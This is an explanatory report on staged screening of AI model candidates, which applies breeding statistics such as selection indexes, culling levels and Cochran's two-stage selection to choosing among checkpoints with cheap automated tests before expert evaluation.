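# Staged screening of AI models: cheap automated tests before costly human evaluation

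## What staged screening is

Staged screening is a way of choosing among many candidates when evaluating each one carefully would cost too much. Suppose a company has 100 candidate versions of a language model. It runs an automated test on all of them, keeps the ten with the highest scores, and rejects the other 90 based on their scores alone. Human experts then spend some weeks evaluating the ten and choose one for release.

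Developers end up with so many candidates because each training run produces checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals, and developers can fine-tune each checkpoint (train it further on narrower material) in several ways. Hugging Face's *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide from a company that hosts publicly available models, recommends tests that are cheap and quick to run, because developers will want to repeat them in many experiments and on intermediate checkpoints.

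A real pipeline can have more stages than the one above. *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking* (Xu, Li and Salas, 2026) describes one for choosing among checkpoints, here fine-tuned variants of a model that handles both images and text. A language model first grades each checkpoint's answers one at a time, which eliminates the checkpoints with clearly inferior average grades. This judge model then ranks the answers of four to six checkpoints side by side and compares near-ties in pairs. People review only a small set of cases that are still unclear, and their verdicts serve as a check on the judge model's ranking.

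Evaluators screen in stages because expert time is expensive. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how long it takes to grade AI-written summaries of patients' medical records. Physicians took about 600 seconds per summary. An automated judge, OpenAI's o3-mini model with a grading form and five worked examples in its prompt, took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. Its grades agreed well with the physicians' (0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement on single summaries does not guarantee a correct ranking of whole models.

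With 200 summaries from each candidate, those figures come to more than 3,300 hours of physicians' time for all 100 candidates in the pipeline above. Screening first reduces that to about 330 hours for the ten survivors, plus roughly 1,000 dollars for the automated judge. Even 330 hours is a serious expense. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study in which 51 lawyers graded sample legal work, valued 242 hours of their grading at about 48,500 dollars.

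A *candidate* is one of the options the developer chooses among: a model, a checkpoint, a variant of a model, or a single piece of a model's work, such as one draft of an answer. A *trait* is a property of a candidate that matters to the final decision, such as accuracy, honesty or writing quality. The *cheap screen* is the automated test that every candidate takes to determine which ones go further. "Cheap" is relative. In *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI systems try to replicate published AI research, automated grading costs about 66 dollars per submission, still far less than an expert would charge. The *final judgement* is the costly evaluation, usually by human experts, that the cheap screen stands in for. The *proportion kept* is the share of candidates that survives a stage, 10% in the example.

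How good a screen is depends largely on the *screen correlation*, which is the correlation between the automated scores and the experts' final judgements if all 100 candidates received both. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, the automated scores put the candidates in exactly the experts' order, so the ten survivors are the experts' top ten. If the two scores are unrelated, the correlation is 0, the ten survivors amount to a random draw, and the best candidate has a one in ten chance of being among them. Real screens mostly fall somewhere in between. A single correlation can also hide which traits a screen misses, since a test may track accuracy closely and honesty hardly at all.

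A *false rejection* is a candidate that the cheap screen discards but the final judgement would have accepted. No later stage corrects this mistake, so it does more harm than letting a weak candidate through. A weak candidate that reaches the last ten takes up some of the experts' time before they reject it.

### Why false rejections go unseen

After the screening, the company has automated scores for all 100 candidates but expert judgements for only the ten that passed. It can count how many of those ten the experts liked, but not how many of the 90 rejects they would have liked. It also can't calculate the screen correlation, which requires both scores for all 100.

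If most of the items that pass a cheap screen turn out to be good, that is only weak evidence that the screen works well, because it may also have rejected good items. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) checked an automated judge that accepted or rejected short written explanations of why an image persuades. Human raters reviewed the same explanations, including those the judge had rejected. The human majority accepted 238 of the 247 explanations that the judge accepted (96%), but also accepted 33 that it had rejected. The judge had therefore rejected about 12% of the 271 explanations that the humans accepted. Raters who saw only the explanations the judge accepted would not have found those 33.

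Automated test scores also don't show whether the test is a good measure of what matters. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models whose beliefs each had a test score and a separate true value. Models with higher test scores left more descendants. Eicher varied the correlation between score and value from 0 to 1. Across that range, the final average test score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43, while the final average true value went from about −0.03 to 0.40. The simulation is very simple, but someone who watched only its test scores could not have distinguished a test with no correlation to true value from one with perfect correlation.

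The same gap occurs in other fields. Machine-learning researchers call it *selective labels*. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. For example, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases the defendant. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives this example alongside loans and school admissions. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points to a closely related problem in medicine, verification bias, citing Begg and Greenes (1983). When a doctor or a first test determines which patients get the definitive test, estimates of the first test's accuracy can be wrong.

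*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid, for example by reweighting or extrapolating from the accepted ones. These estimates are reliable only to the extent that the two groups are similar. If a developer keeps only the ten best-scoring models, none of them scored like the 90 rejected ones, so any estimate for the 90 relies entirely on extrapolation. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often cannot correct for selective labels.

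A developer that kept the file of a discarded model can still have experts evaluate it, because the model works exactly as it did before. A court lacks this advantage, since a defendant held in custody has no record of conduct on bail. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that, as with the defendant, never come about for those rejected.

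To check for false rejections, a developer can send the experts a random sample of rejects along with the finalists, but a small sample may miss them. Suppose the experts would have accepted 20 of the 90 rejects. Five rejects drawn at random would include none of those 20 about 28% of the time, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the screen was losing nothing. A larger sample would make this mistake less likely, but each reject takes as much expert time as a finalist, and the screen is meant to save that time.

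### The comparison with breeding

Cattle breeders have the same problem, but their full test takes years. A bull gives no milk, so they judge him by his daughters' milk, in a test called a progeny trial. They therefore measure many young animals cheaply and put only a few through the trial. Crop breeders also start with many varieties and can grow only some of them in large field trials. Since the 1940s, breeders and statisticians have been working out how much breeders gain and lose by selecting in stages.

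| Breeding | AI development |
|---|---|
| An animal or a plant variety | A candidate model |
| A measurement on the young animal or plant | A cheap automated test |
| A progeny trial | Expert evaluation |
| A generation | A model release |

The screen correlation closely resembles a measure used in plant breeding. *Multiple Trait Selection*, a textbook chapter by Beavis, Lamkey and colleagues, uses the term "accuracy of selection" for the correlation between a plant's score and its true genetic worth. Breeders have also studied how to select for several traits, whether one at a time over successive generations (tandem selection), with a minimum for each trait (independent culling levels) or by one weighted score (a selection index).

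A short search found no work that applies independent culling levels or tandem selection to AI evaluation. The mapping in the table is therefore this report's own, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Some researchers have borrowed from related parts of biology. Eicher's simulation does so, but it has a single test and no stages. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies the breeder's equation, a formula for how far selection shifts a trait in one generation, to image generators that learn from their own output. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, matches terms from population genetics to families of AI models and treats merging two models as a form of sexual reproduction. These last two works concern how abilities survive or disappear as models learn from earlier models, rather than how to choose which candidates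 experts evaluate.

### Where the comparison is loose

Unlike a breeder, who mostly has to take an animal as it is, a developer can retrain a candidate model that falls short and test it again, and models built on that candidate can inherit what the retraining added. Gilestro compares this to the inheritance of acquired characters, which Lamarck proposed and biologists rejected. If the screen wrongly rejects a candidate with a useful trait, the developer may still be able to train that trait into one of the candidates that passed. But somebody has to know that the trait is missing, and quite possibly nobody will if the screen did not measure it and the experts never saw the candidate that had it.

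A model release also corresponds only roughly to a generation in breeding. Calves descend from the animals the breeder selected, but a company may start its next release from a new base model. The model selected last year then influences the new one only through the data and methods the developers carry over.

AI candidates are also few and closely related. Beavis and colleagues derive their formulas for expected gain by assuming that traits follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, but a developer with 20 checkpoints from one training run has a much smaller and less smoothly distributed set. Hugging Face alone passed three million models by 2026, according to Gilestro, but most models in public repositories derive from a few foundation models.

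Closely related checkpoints tend to get similar scores, so noise in the test can decide which of them pass. When Xu and colleagues repeated their evaluation on different subsets of the test data, grading answers one at a time had a consistency of only 0.38 in choosing the top checkpoint, against 0.82 for side-by-side ranking. Grading one at a time was the cheapest of their methods and the least stable, at least among near-equals, and they use it only to remove clearly inferior checkpoints, which is easier. Losing one of two nearly identical checkpoints does little harm, but the loss can matter more when two checkpoints with the same score differ on a trait that the test does not cover.

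The last difference is probably the most serious. A calf's weight doesn't depend on the scale, but a model's score may depend heavily on the test if the questions appeared in its training data. Stanford University's (2025) account of a cheaper evaluation method describes a question bank from which the researchers remove such "contaminated" questions and add new ones. Developers can cause the same problem without any leak by adjusting their training until the score rises. In both cases the screening score can rise while the final judgement stays the same, so a correlation between the two measured on last year's candidates may no longer hold for this year's.

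## Three ways breeders select for several traits

Breeders usually want to improve several traits in an animal or a crop. A pig farmer, for example, wants pigs that grow fast and sows that raise many piglets, but the best sow for one trait may be mediocre for the other. Hazel and Lush (1942), in *The Efficiency of Three Methods of Selection*, compared three ways of choosing parents for several traits: tandem selection, independent culling levels and the selection index. They counted a method as more efficient if it brought more genetic improvement for the same time and effort.

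Suppose a breeder has four sows, scores each of them out of 100 for growth and for litter size, and can keep two.

| Sow | Growth | Litter size | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| B | 70 | 68 | 138 |
| C | 58 | 90 | 148 |
| D | 62 | 61 | 123 |

If the breeder uses tandem selection and starts with growth, A and B stay. The breeder selects for growth over several generations until it is good enough, and only then selects for litter size. A developer does something similar when training a model for one goal and then for another.

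With independent culling levels, the breeder sets a minimum for each trait, here 60, and keeps B and D. C has by far the largest litters but misses the growth minimum by two points. D has the lowest sum of the four but is kept because it meets every minimum.

The weights in a selection index can change which sows stay. If the index counts the two traits equally, C and A stay because they have the highest sums. If growth counts double, A and B stay, with C two points behind.

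Hazel and Lush calculated that, for independent and equally important traits, the index gives the largest expected gain, culling levels the next largest and tandem selection the smallest. Smith (1936) had proposed the index for plants a few years earlier, to deal with a problem much like that of the cheap screen. Plant breeders made their early selections on visible characters they believed were linked to the traits they wanted, such as large ears of grain as a sign of high yield, but they usually didn't know how much weight to give each sign. Smith looked for the weighted combination of visible characters that best indicated a plant's genetic value.

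### How much each method gains

Almost two decades later, Young (1961), in *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection*, extended the comparison to traits that differ in importance or are correlated. The calculation rests on a formula that Lush published in 1945 and that Fehr (2024), in *Principles of Cultivar Development*, still teaches to plant breeders:

genetic gain per cycle of selection = heritability × selection differential

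The selection differential is the difference between the average of the selected parents and that of the whole population. *Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait that is due to inherited genetic differences. If the selected parents come from litters two piglets above average and the heritability of litter size is 0.1, their offspring's advantage will be only 0.2 piglets. The rest of the parents' advantage came from feed, housing and luck. A developer who picks one finished model breeds nothing from it, so the nearest counterpart to heritability is probably the share of a difference in test scores that would reappear on new questions.

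Young combined heritability with two other quantities to get the *relative importance* of a trait:

relative importance = economic weight × heritability × standard deviation

The economic weight is the profit from improving the trait by one unit, and the standard deviation measures how much animals differ in it. Suppose one trait is worth two dollars per unit and has a heritability of 0.2, while another is worth one dollar per unit and has a heritability of 0.4. If both have a standard deviation of 10 units, each has a relative importance of 4. A valuable trait can be a poor target for selection if its heritability is low or if animals differ little in it.

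With these definitions, the gains for uncorrelated traits follow from the bell curve. Take two traits, each with a relative importance of 1, and a breeder who keeps the top 10% of animals. On whatever score the breeder uses, the animals kept average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Tandem selection uses only one trait, so it gains 1.755. An index uses both, and because the traits are uncorrelated, its standard deviation is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The index therefore gains 1.41 × 1.755, or 2.48.

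Culling levels fall between the two. For 10% of the animals to pass both minimums, 31.6% must pass each one, because 0.316 × 0.316 is 0.10. Selection on each trait is therefore much milder. The survivors average about 1.125 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, for a total gain of 2.25.

When traits are equally important and uncorrelated, the advantage of the index over tandem selection is the square root of the number of traits, or 1.73 for three traits, regardless of how many animals the breeder keeps. Its advantage over culling levels does depend on how many animals the breeder keeps, as Young's figures for two uncorrelated traits show. Each entry below is the gain from the index divided by the gain from the other method.

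| Importance of first trait to second | Index against tandem | Index against culling, keeping 80% | Index against culling, keeping 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| 2 to 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 3 to 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 to 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Most of the advantage disappears when one trait is clearly more important than the other. When one trait is three times as important, the best policy under culling levels is to almost ignore the lesser trait, which in effect makes culling selection for a single trait. Young concluded that the choice of method matters only when the traits are about equally important, and that breeders could often find out from a quick calculation of relative importance that they didn't need a sophisticated method.

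The figures for tandem selection are somewhat high, though, because they assume that the breeder knows which trait is most important and selects for it. Finney (1962), in *Genetic gains under three methods of selection*, suggested that a breeder with little advance information should expect only the average of the gains from the different traits. When one trait is twice as important as the other, that average is 1.5, compared with 2.24 for the index, so the index gains 49% more instead of 12%.

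The index's advantage over tandem selection also depends on the correlation between the traits. For two equally important traits with the same heritability and spread, the index produces √(2 / (1 + ρ)) times the gain of tandem selection, where ρ is the correlation between the animals' measured scores on the two traits. That is about 15% more gain at a correlation of 0.5 and twice as much at −0.5. When measured scores tend to move in opposite directions, adding them cancels some of the variation that isn't inherited, so the sum is a better guide to the animal's genetic worth than either score alone.

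Culling levels also work less well when two traits are negatively correlated, because animals that do well on one trait tend to do badly on the other, so few pass both minimums. At a correlation of −0.5, the index gains 22% more than culling levels if the breeder keeps 10% of the animals, and 43% more if the breeder keeps half. At a correlation of 0.5, the index's advantage is only 3% to 5%. If two qualities of an AI model tend to trade off, for instance caution and helpfulness, separate pass marks could be an inefficient way to select for both.

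### Where to set the minimums

Young also calculated the best minimums for culling levels. If a breeder wants to keep 10% of the animals and selects on two uncorrelated traits, the first twice as important as the second, the best policy is to keep the animals in both the top 14% on the first trait and the top 71% on the second (0.14 × 0.71 ≈ 0.10). The breeder should be very strict about the more important trait and use the other only to remove the worst 29%.

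The gain depends on where the breeder sets the minimums. With the 14% and 71% cut-offs, the survivors average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean on the first trait and 0.48 on the second. Since the first trait counts double, the total gain is 2 × 1.59 + 0.48, or 3.66. If the breeder instead keeps 31.6% on each trait, the gain drops to 3.38. Selecting on the first trait alone would give 3.51. So adding a minimum on the second trait raises the gain if it is lenient and lowers it if it is as strict as the minimum on the first. The index gives the largest gain, 3.92.

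Culling levels work less well as the number of traits grows. Finney notes that when the measured traits are uncorrelated, the fraction of the population that survives is the product of the fractions that pass each minimum. With ten uncorrelated traits and minimums that each pass 90% of candidates, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, pass all ten.

Most of those rejects fail only one of the ten tests. Out of 100 candidates, about 39 fail exactly one, which is more than the 35 that pass all ten. If all ten traits are equally important, an index that also keeps 35% of candidates gains roughly 70% more than the ten minimums do. With two traits, the index's advantage is never close to that large unless the traits are negatively correlated.

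Real tests usually reject some of the same candidates, so more candidates pass all of them than would if the tests were independent. In the extreme case, all ten tests reject the same 10% of candidates, and 90% pass. A developer who adds a new pass mark therefore needs to know how many candidates it rejects that the others would have let through, and can't tell this from the new test's own pass rate.

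### Why breeders still cull in stages

Breeders still use culling levels, mainly because of cost, even though the index never gains less in these calculations. An index needs a measurement of every trait on every animal before the breeder can reject any. With culling levels, the breeder can measure the first trait, reject the animals that fail, and measure the second trait only on the rest.

In the example with the 14% and 71% cut-offs, a breeder who starts with the important trait has to measure the second trait on only 14 of every 100 animals. Compared with the index, this gives up about 7% of the gain and saves 86% of the second measurements, which is a very good trade if the second measurement is a progeny trial that takes years. The saving depends on the order, because a breeder who starts with the lesser trait still has to measure the important one on 71 of every 100 animals.

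Iowa State University's plant-breeding textbook uses the term *multistage selection* for selecting on different traits at different stages. Staged screening of AI models has the same form, except that the cheap first test is often a proxy for the later human evaluation rather than a measure of a separate trait. The statistician William Cochran worked out the gains from two such stages for crop varieties.

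An index is also more work to construct. Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, lists what a breeder has to know: the economic value, standard deviation and heritability of each trait, and the measured and genetic correlations between each pair. That makes eight numbers for two traits and 120 for ten, 90 of them correlations. Hazel built three indexes from records of the pig herd at Iowa's experiment station between 1937 and 1940, and warned that such indexes are subject to revision. A review by Lin (1978) lists among the limitations of the index that these numbers are estimated with error, that economic weights are hard to set, and that selection itself changes the numbers. The advantage Young found for the index assumes that the breeder's numbers are right. He recommended culling levels in some cases where selection is intense, because the index is only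 slightly better there and culling is simpler.

Finney raised a more basic objection to the comparison's assumption that the breeder wants the highest possible weighted sum of the traits, so that enough of one can always make up for a lack of another. Sometimes the breeder wants to improve one trait as far as possible with only a small risk that certain others fall below a limit. Culling levels may then compare better with the index. This seems to apply to some traits of AI models. If a model readily helps people make weapons, few developers would accept better coding as compensation, and a minimum expresses that more directly than a weight does.

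Finney also warned against trusting the predicted gains over several rounds of selection. The formulas assume that traits follow a bell curve, but a single round of any of the three methods distorts that curve. Once the distortion is appreciable, the formulas usually predict more gain than the breeder will get. Selection also reduces the genetic variation in every trait correlated with the selection score, which leaves less variation for the next round. Both effects are strongest when heritability is high and the breeder keeps few animals, which is also when selection achieves most. Finney thought several generations of mild selection might pass before the errors became important, but they could grow quickly if the breeder kept less than 10% of the animals each time.

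Breeding partly restores the curve between generations, because offspring inherit new combinations of their parents' genes. Nothing similar happens between two stages of screening the same candidates. The second test starts with the distorted set left by the first, so predicted gains from later stages should be trusted less in model screening than in Finney's herds.

### Fertility in Holstein cows

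Selecting for one trait often changes others. Breeders call this a *correlated response*. It occurs when some of the same genes affect both traits, or when the genes for them lie close together and tend to be inherited together. It can occur even when breeders select on an index. Young describes an index for sheep that combined fleece weight with the number of crimps, the small waves in a wool fibre. At the prices and correlations of the time, selecting on that index would be expected to reduce the number of crimps each generation. A breeder who objected to this could hold the number of crimps constant while selecting for fleece weight, using either a specially built index or suitably chosen culling levels, but this works only for traits that the breeder measures.

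American dairy breeders spent decades selecting Holstein cows for milk without measuring the genetics of fertility. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield rose 79%, from 6,309 kg per cow in 1964 to 11,324 kg in 2004. By 2004, cows took about 30 days longer to conceive.

Feed, housing or farm routines could also have caused the delay, so a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that selection did. But since 1964 the University of Minnesota had kept a group of unselected Holsteins alongside a group selected for milk, under the same management. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected group, while in the selected group milk yield rose and fertility fell, both at a nearly constant rate. Since nobody was breeding for lower fertility, Ma and colleagues conclude that the fall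 was an indirect effect of selecting for milk.

They also compared the DNA of selected and unselected cattle and found 234 regions of the genome with signs of selection. Of these, 125 contained or lay near genes with a documented role in fertility. In the regions with such genes, variants that raised milk yield were more likely to lower fertility than such variants were across the whole genome. This supports the explanation that harmful variants of fertility genes spread because they were inherited with variants that breeders wanted for milk, although the Minnesota herds are the more direct evidence that selection lowered fertility.

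Breeders left fertility out partly because its heritability was so low, around 0.04. Farms had recorded calving dates for many years, but for this reason nobody routinely turned them into genetic evaluations, according to *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility* (VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues, 2004). Breeders also wrongly believed that better management would make up for any genetic loss, according to the review *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*.

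Selection could affect fertility considerably despite its low heritability, because heritability is a share of the total variation, and the total was huge. In the data of VanRaden and colleagues, the time from calving to a cow's last insemination averaged 141 days, with a standard deviation of 75. With a heritability of 0.04, the genetic part of that has a standard deviation of √0.04 × 75, or 15 days. They estimated the genetic correlation between milk yield and days open, the time from calving to conception, at 0.38. Breeders kept increasing milk yield for forty years, and each genetic standard deviation of extra milk would add very roughly 0.38 × 15, or six days, to days open.

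The correlation between the cows' milk yields and their days open was only 0.11, because so much else affects when a cow conceives. A farmer comparing cows would hardly have noticed it. But the genetic correlation, which determines how the next generation changes, was more than three times as strong. The same could happen with AI models if developers repeatedly build on the winners of one test, so a weak correlation between two scores in any one set of models would be poor evidence that selecting on one leaves the other unchanged.

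Selection probably caused only part of the decline. VanRaden and colleagues calculated that genetic trends explained only about 40% of the nationwide increase in days open. Norman (2009) cites a severe local decline, in which the pregnancy rate of Holsteins in Florida and Georgia fell from 22% in the late 1970s to 12% in the early 2000s. The pregnancy rate is the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day cycle. VanRaden and colleagues found that calving in spring, with the hot months ahead, was especially bad for fertility in the Southeast. The Minnesota experiment shows that selection for milk lowered fertility, but it doesn't show how much of the national decline was due to selection.

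The turnaround in cow fertility began before breeders selected for fertility directly, according to *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*, an Ag Proud article by a geneticist at the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which calculates the official American evaluations. The national selection index concentrated on production until 1994, when it added productive life, a measure of how long cows stay in the herd. Cows that conceive easily tend to stay longer, so selecting for long life also favours fertility. The genetic trend for Holstein fertility became nearly flat after 1994, and VanRaden and colleagues suggest the new trait as a possible reason. The pregnancy rate began to recover around 2000.

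National fertility evaluations for bulls and cows appeared in February 2003 and entered the index that August. Ag Proud reports that between 2010 and 2020 the average number of inseminations per conception in Holsteins fell from 2.5 to 2.0, and the genetic trends for both milk and fertility were favourable. Fertility needed only a small weight in the index for this. The pregnancy rate of a bull's daughters counts for about 5%, and two related measures together count for 1.7%. UW–Madison Extension's *Cow fertility in the post-genomic era* attributes part of the improvement to DNA testing, which makes fertility predictions considerably more reliable than those based on an animal's parents alone.

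Better management also helped. The review *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that the pregnancy rate has risen faster since 2000 than the genetic trend can explain, and attributes part of the rise to methods such as timed insemination. But genes still matter under identical management. In a study the review describes, first-time mothers in the best quarter for genetic fertility conceived 165 days after calving, compared with 195 days for those in the worst quarter. For older cows, the figures were 140 and 176 days.

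Even after adding fertility to the index, breeders had to keep checking how they measured it. The old formula for the pregnancy rate assumed that every farm waits 50 days after calving before inseminating a cow. Many farms now choose other waiting periods, and a cow whose farmer waits longer could look less fertile than she is. In 2024 the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding began a review, partly because the official genetic trends were moving in unexpected directions for traits that farmers were selecting for heavily. The ratings of more than 55% of young bulls had also kept falling from one evaluation to the next, when roughly equal numbers should rise and fall. In August 2026 the Council introduced a formula that uses each herd's own waiting period, along with other corrections. Its *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) reports that the revised figures for Holsteins show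 a clearer upward trend in fertility than the old ones. The estimated heritability of the pregnancy rate also rose from 1.4% to 2.9%.

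## Cochran's two-stage selection of crop varieties

A plant breeder who can't give every new variety a large field trial can grow them all on a few plots in the first year, drop most, and give the survivors more plots in the second year. In *Improvement by Means of Selection* (1951), William Cochran worked out how many to drop in the first year. His formula applies to any two tests where candidates must pass the first to reach the second.

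Cochran had practical experience with field trials. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he left Cambridge in 1934 without a doctorate to work at the English agricultural research station Rothamsted. During his six years there, he and Frank Yates developed methods for analysing long-term crop experiments and studied the effects of selection in non-random samples.

### The gain from a single test

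If the breeder selects only once, the expected gain is

G = ρ × i

Here ρ is the screen correlation, in this case between a variety's yield in the trial and its true yield (its average over an unlimited number of plots). The *selection intensity*, i, is the average test score of the varieties kept, in standard deviations above the average of all varieties. For scores that follow a bell curve, i = z / a, where a is the proportion kept and z is the height of the curve at the cut-off. G is in standard deviations of true yield.

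The correlation matters because part of a high score is luck. The top 10% of varieties average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on the test, but with a correlation of 0.5, their true yields average only half that, or 0.88.

Stricter selection brings diminishing returns. The intensity is 0.80 if the breeder keeps half the varieties, 1.755 for 10% and 2.67 for 1%. Going from 10% to 1% means rejecting nine out of ten of the remaining varieties but raises the gain by only about half. Doubling the correlation doubles the gain, so improving the test often raises the gain more than adding candidates does.

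### Spreading the culling over two years

In Cochran's main example, the breeder wants to keep one in 24 varieties and has the same number of plots in each of two years. The correlation between first-year yield and true yield is only 0.25, because soil and chance affect a small plot's yield far more than the variety does.

If the breeder does all the culling after year one, the gain is 0.25 × 2.14, or 0.534. If the breeder instead grows every variety in both years and culls at the end, each variety's average comes from twice as many plots, which raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.34 and the gain to 0.733.

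Both plans use the land badly. If the breeder instead keeps one sixth of the varieties after year one, each survivor can have six times as many plots in year two. The breeder then uses the results of both years to choose a quarter of the survivors. The gain is 1.035, which is 41% more than from growing every variety twice on the same land.

Cochran's formula for the gain from two stages is

G = (ρ₁ × z₁ × I₂ + ρ₂ × z₂ × I₁) / (a₁ × a₂)

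The table explains each symbol and gives its value when the breeder keeps one sixth and then one quarter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ρ₁ | Correlation of the first-year score with true yield | 0.25 |
| ρ₂ | Correlation of the two-year score with true yield | 0.564 |
| a₁ | Proportion of all varieties kept after year one | 1/6 |
| a₂ | Proportion of those survivors kept after year two | 1/4 |
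| z₁ | Height of the bell curve at the first-year cut-off | 0.250 |
| z₂ | Height of the bell curve at the two-year cut-off | 0.175 |
| I₁ | Chance that a variety exactly at the two-year cut-off passed in year one | 0.328 |
| I₂ | Chance that a variety exactly at the first-year cut-off passes in year two | 0.170 |

The two products are 0.0106 and 0.0324. Dividing their sum by 1/24 gives about 1.03, which matches Cochran's figure apart from rounding. If nothing were culled in year two, a₂ and I₂ would be 1 and z₂ would be 0, and the formula would reduce to the one for a single test, ρ₁ × z₁ / a₁.

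I₁ and I₂ account for the overlap between the two cuts. Many of the varieties that would fail in year two have already failed in year one, so the breeder can't simply add the gains from two separate tests.

The next table shows how the gain depends on the first cut. Cochran reported the gains for keeping all, one sixth and one 24th of the varieties, and the others follow from his formula.

| Kept after year one | Plots per survivor in year two, compared with year one | Total gain |
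|---|---|---|
| All | Same | 0.73 |
| 1/2 | 2 times | 0.87 |
| 1/3 | 3 times | 0.95 |
| 1/4 | 4 times | 1.00 |
| 1/6 | 6 times | 1.03 |
| 1/8 | 8 times | 1.03 |
| 1/12 | 12 times | 0.97 |
| 1/24 | No further culling | 0.53 |

Cochran found that the best first-year cut kept about one sixth of the varieties at every correlation he tried. The breeder then keeps one in four of those in the second year, so the two years are about equally strict. Keeping anywhere from an eighth to a quarter in the first year gives a gain within 4% of the best, so the breeder doesn't need a precise estimate of the correlation to choose a sensible plan.

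Two stages help most when the first test is poor. If the first-year correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.25, growing every variety twice would gain 1.35 and the two-stage plan would gain 1.65. The two-stage plan's advantage would then be 22% rather than 41%.

A developer with 24 checkpoints who can grade 2,400 answers in each of two rounds could copy the plan directly. Every checkpoint would answer 100 questions in the first round, and the best four would each answer 600 new questions in the second. The formula slightly overestimates the gain for so few candidates because it assumes a very large population. The best of 24 candidates averages 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, not the 2.14 that the formula uses, so a single test would gain about 9% less than predicted.

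### The correlation among survivors

The varieties that survive the first cut all have fairly high scores on the first test, so their scores differ little, and luck accounts for a larger share of the differences. The first test therefore correlates less strongly with true yield among the survivors than among all varieties, an effect statisticians call *range restriction*.

Cochran's first table shows how large the effect is. When the breeder keeps the top 10%, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.23. The general formula is

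ρ′ = ρ × √(1 − c) / √(1 − c × ρ²)

where ρ′ is the correlation among survivors and c is the share of the variation in test scores that the cut removes. For a bell curve, c = i × (i − k), where k is the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean. Keeping 10% puts k at 1.28 and c at 0.83, so only 17% of the variance in test scores remains.

| Correlation among all candidates | After keeping the top half | After keeping the top 10% |
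|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Even a good screen is therefore poor at ranking the candidates that pass it. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the higher-scoring of two random candidates is the better one about 67% of the time. That falls to about 57% when both candidates scored in the top 10%. A developer who uses an automated test to reduce 100 models to ten shouldn't then use the same scores to choose among the ten, unless nothing better is available.

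A developer who looks only at survivors can also underrate a screen. Suppose experts grade the ten finalists, and their grades have a correlation of 0.23 with the automated scores. The developer might decide that the test is nearly worthless and drop it, but the correlation among all 100 candidates could well be 0.5. If experts can reliably identify the best of any ten candidates, their choice from ten finalists selected by such a screen will average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 if the ten were drawn at random.

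The developer can work backwards from the survivors, because the automated scores of all 100 candidates are known. If u is the standard deviation of those scores divided by the standard deviation among the finalists, and r is the correlation among finalists, the estimate for the full pool is

ρ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With r at 0.23 and u at 2.43, the corrected correlation is 0.5. This correction assumes that score and quality follow the same straight line among the rejects as among the finalists, which nobody can check from the finalists alone. The measured correlation of 0.23 is also very uncertain, because with ten finalists its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.75. Expert grades for some of the rejects would help with both problems.

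The first cut removes most of the variation in test scores but leaves most of the variation in true quality. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of true quality among survivors is still 89% of its original value. The second stage can add so much because the experts choose among candidates that are better on average and still vary in quality nearly as much as before.

Breeders who screen seedlings by their DNA make a similar calculation. *Modeling of genetic gain for single traits from marker-assisted seedling selection* divides the genetic variation in a trait into the part that DNA markers explain and the part they don't. Screening reduces the first part, so the model recalculates heritability with the reduced variation before predicting the gain from field trials. The model leaves the second part unchanged because the screen didn't measure it.

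### Noise and the wrong trait

A screen may have a correlation of 0.25 with the final judgement because it measures the right thing with a lot of noise, as a small plot does with yield, or because it precisely measures something only loosely related to what the experts want. In Cochran's example the only cause is noise, which is why using six times as many plots helps so much.

A simple formula separates the two causes:

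screen correlation = r × √R

R is the *reliability* of the screen, the share of the variation in its scores that would reappear on new questions. The other factor, r, is the correlation a noise-free screen would have with the final judgement. More testing raises R towards 1 but doesn't change r.

The table follows three screens that all start with a correlation of 0.25.

| Amount of testing | Right trait, much noise (r = 1) | Related trait, some noise (r = 0.5) | Loosely related trait, no noise (r = 0.25) |
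|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 times | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 16 times | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 100 times | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

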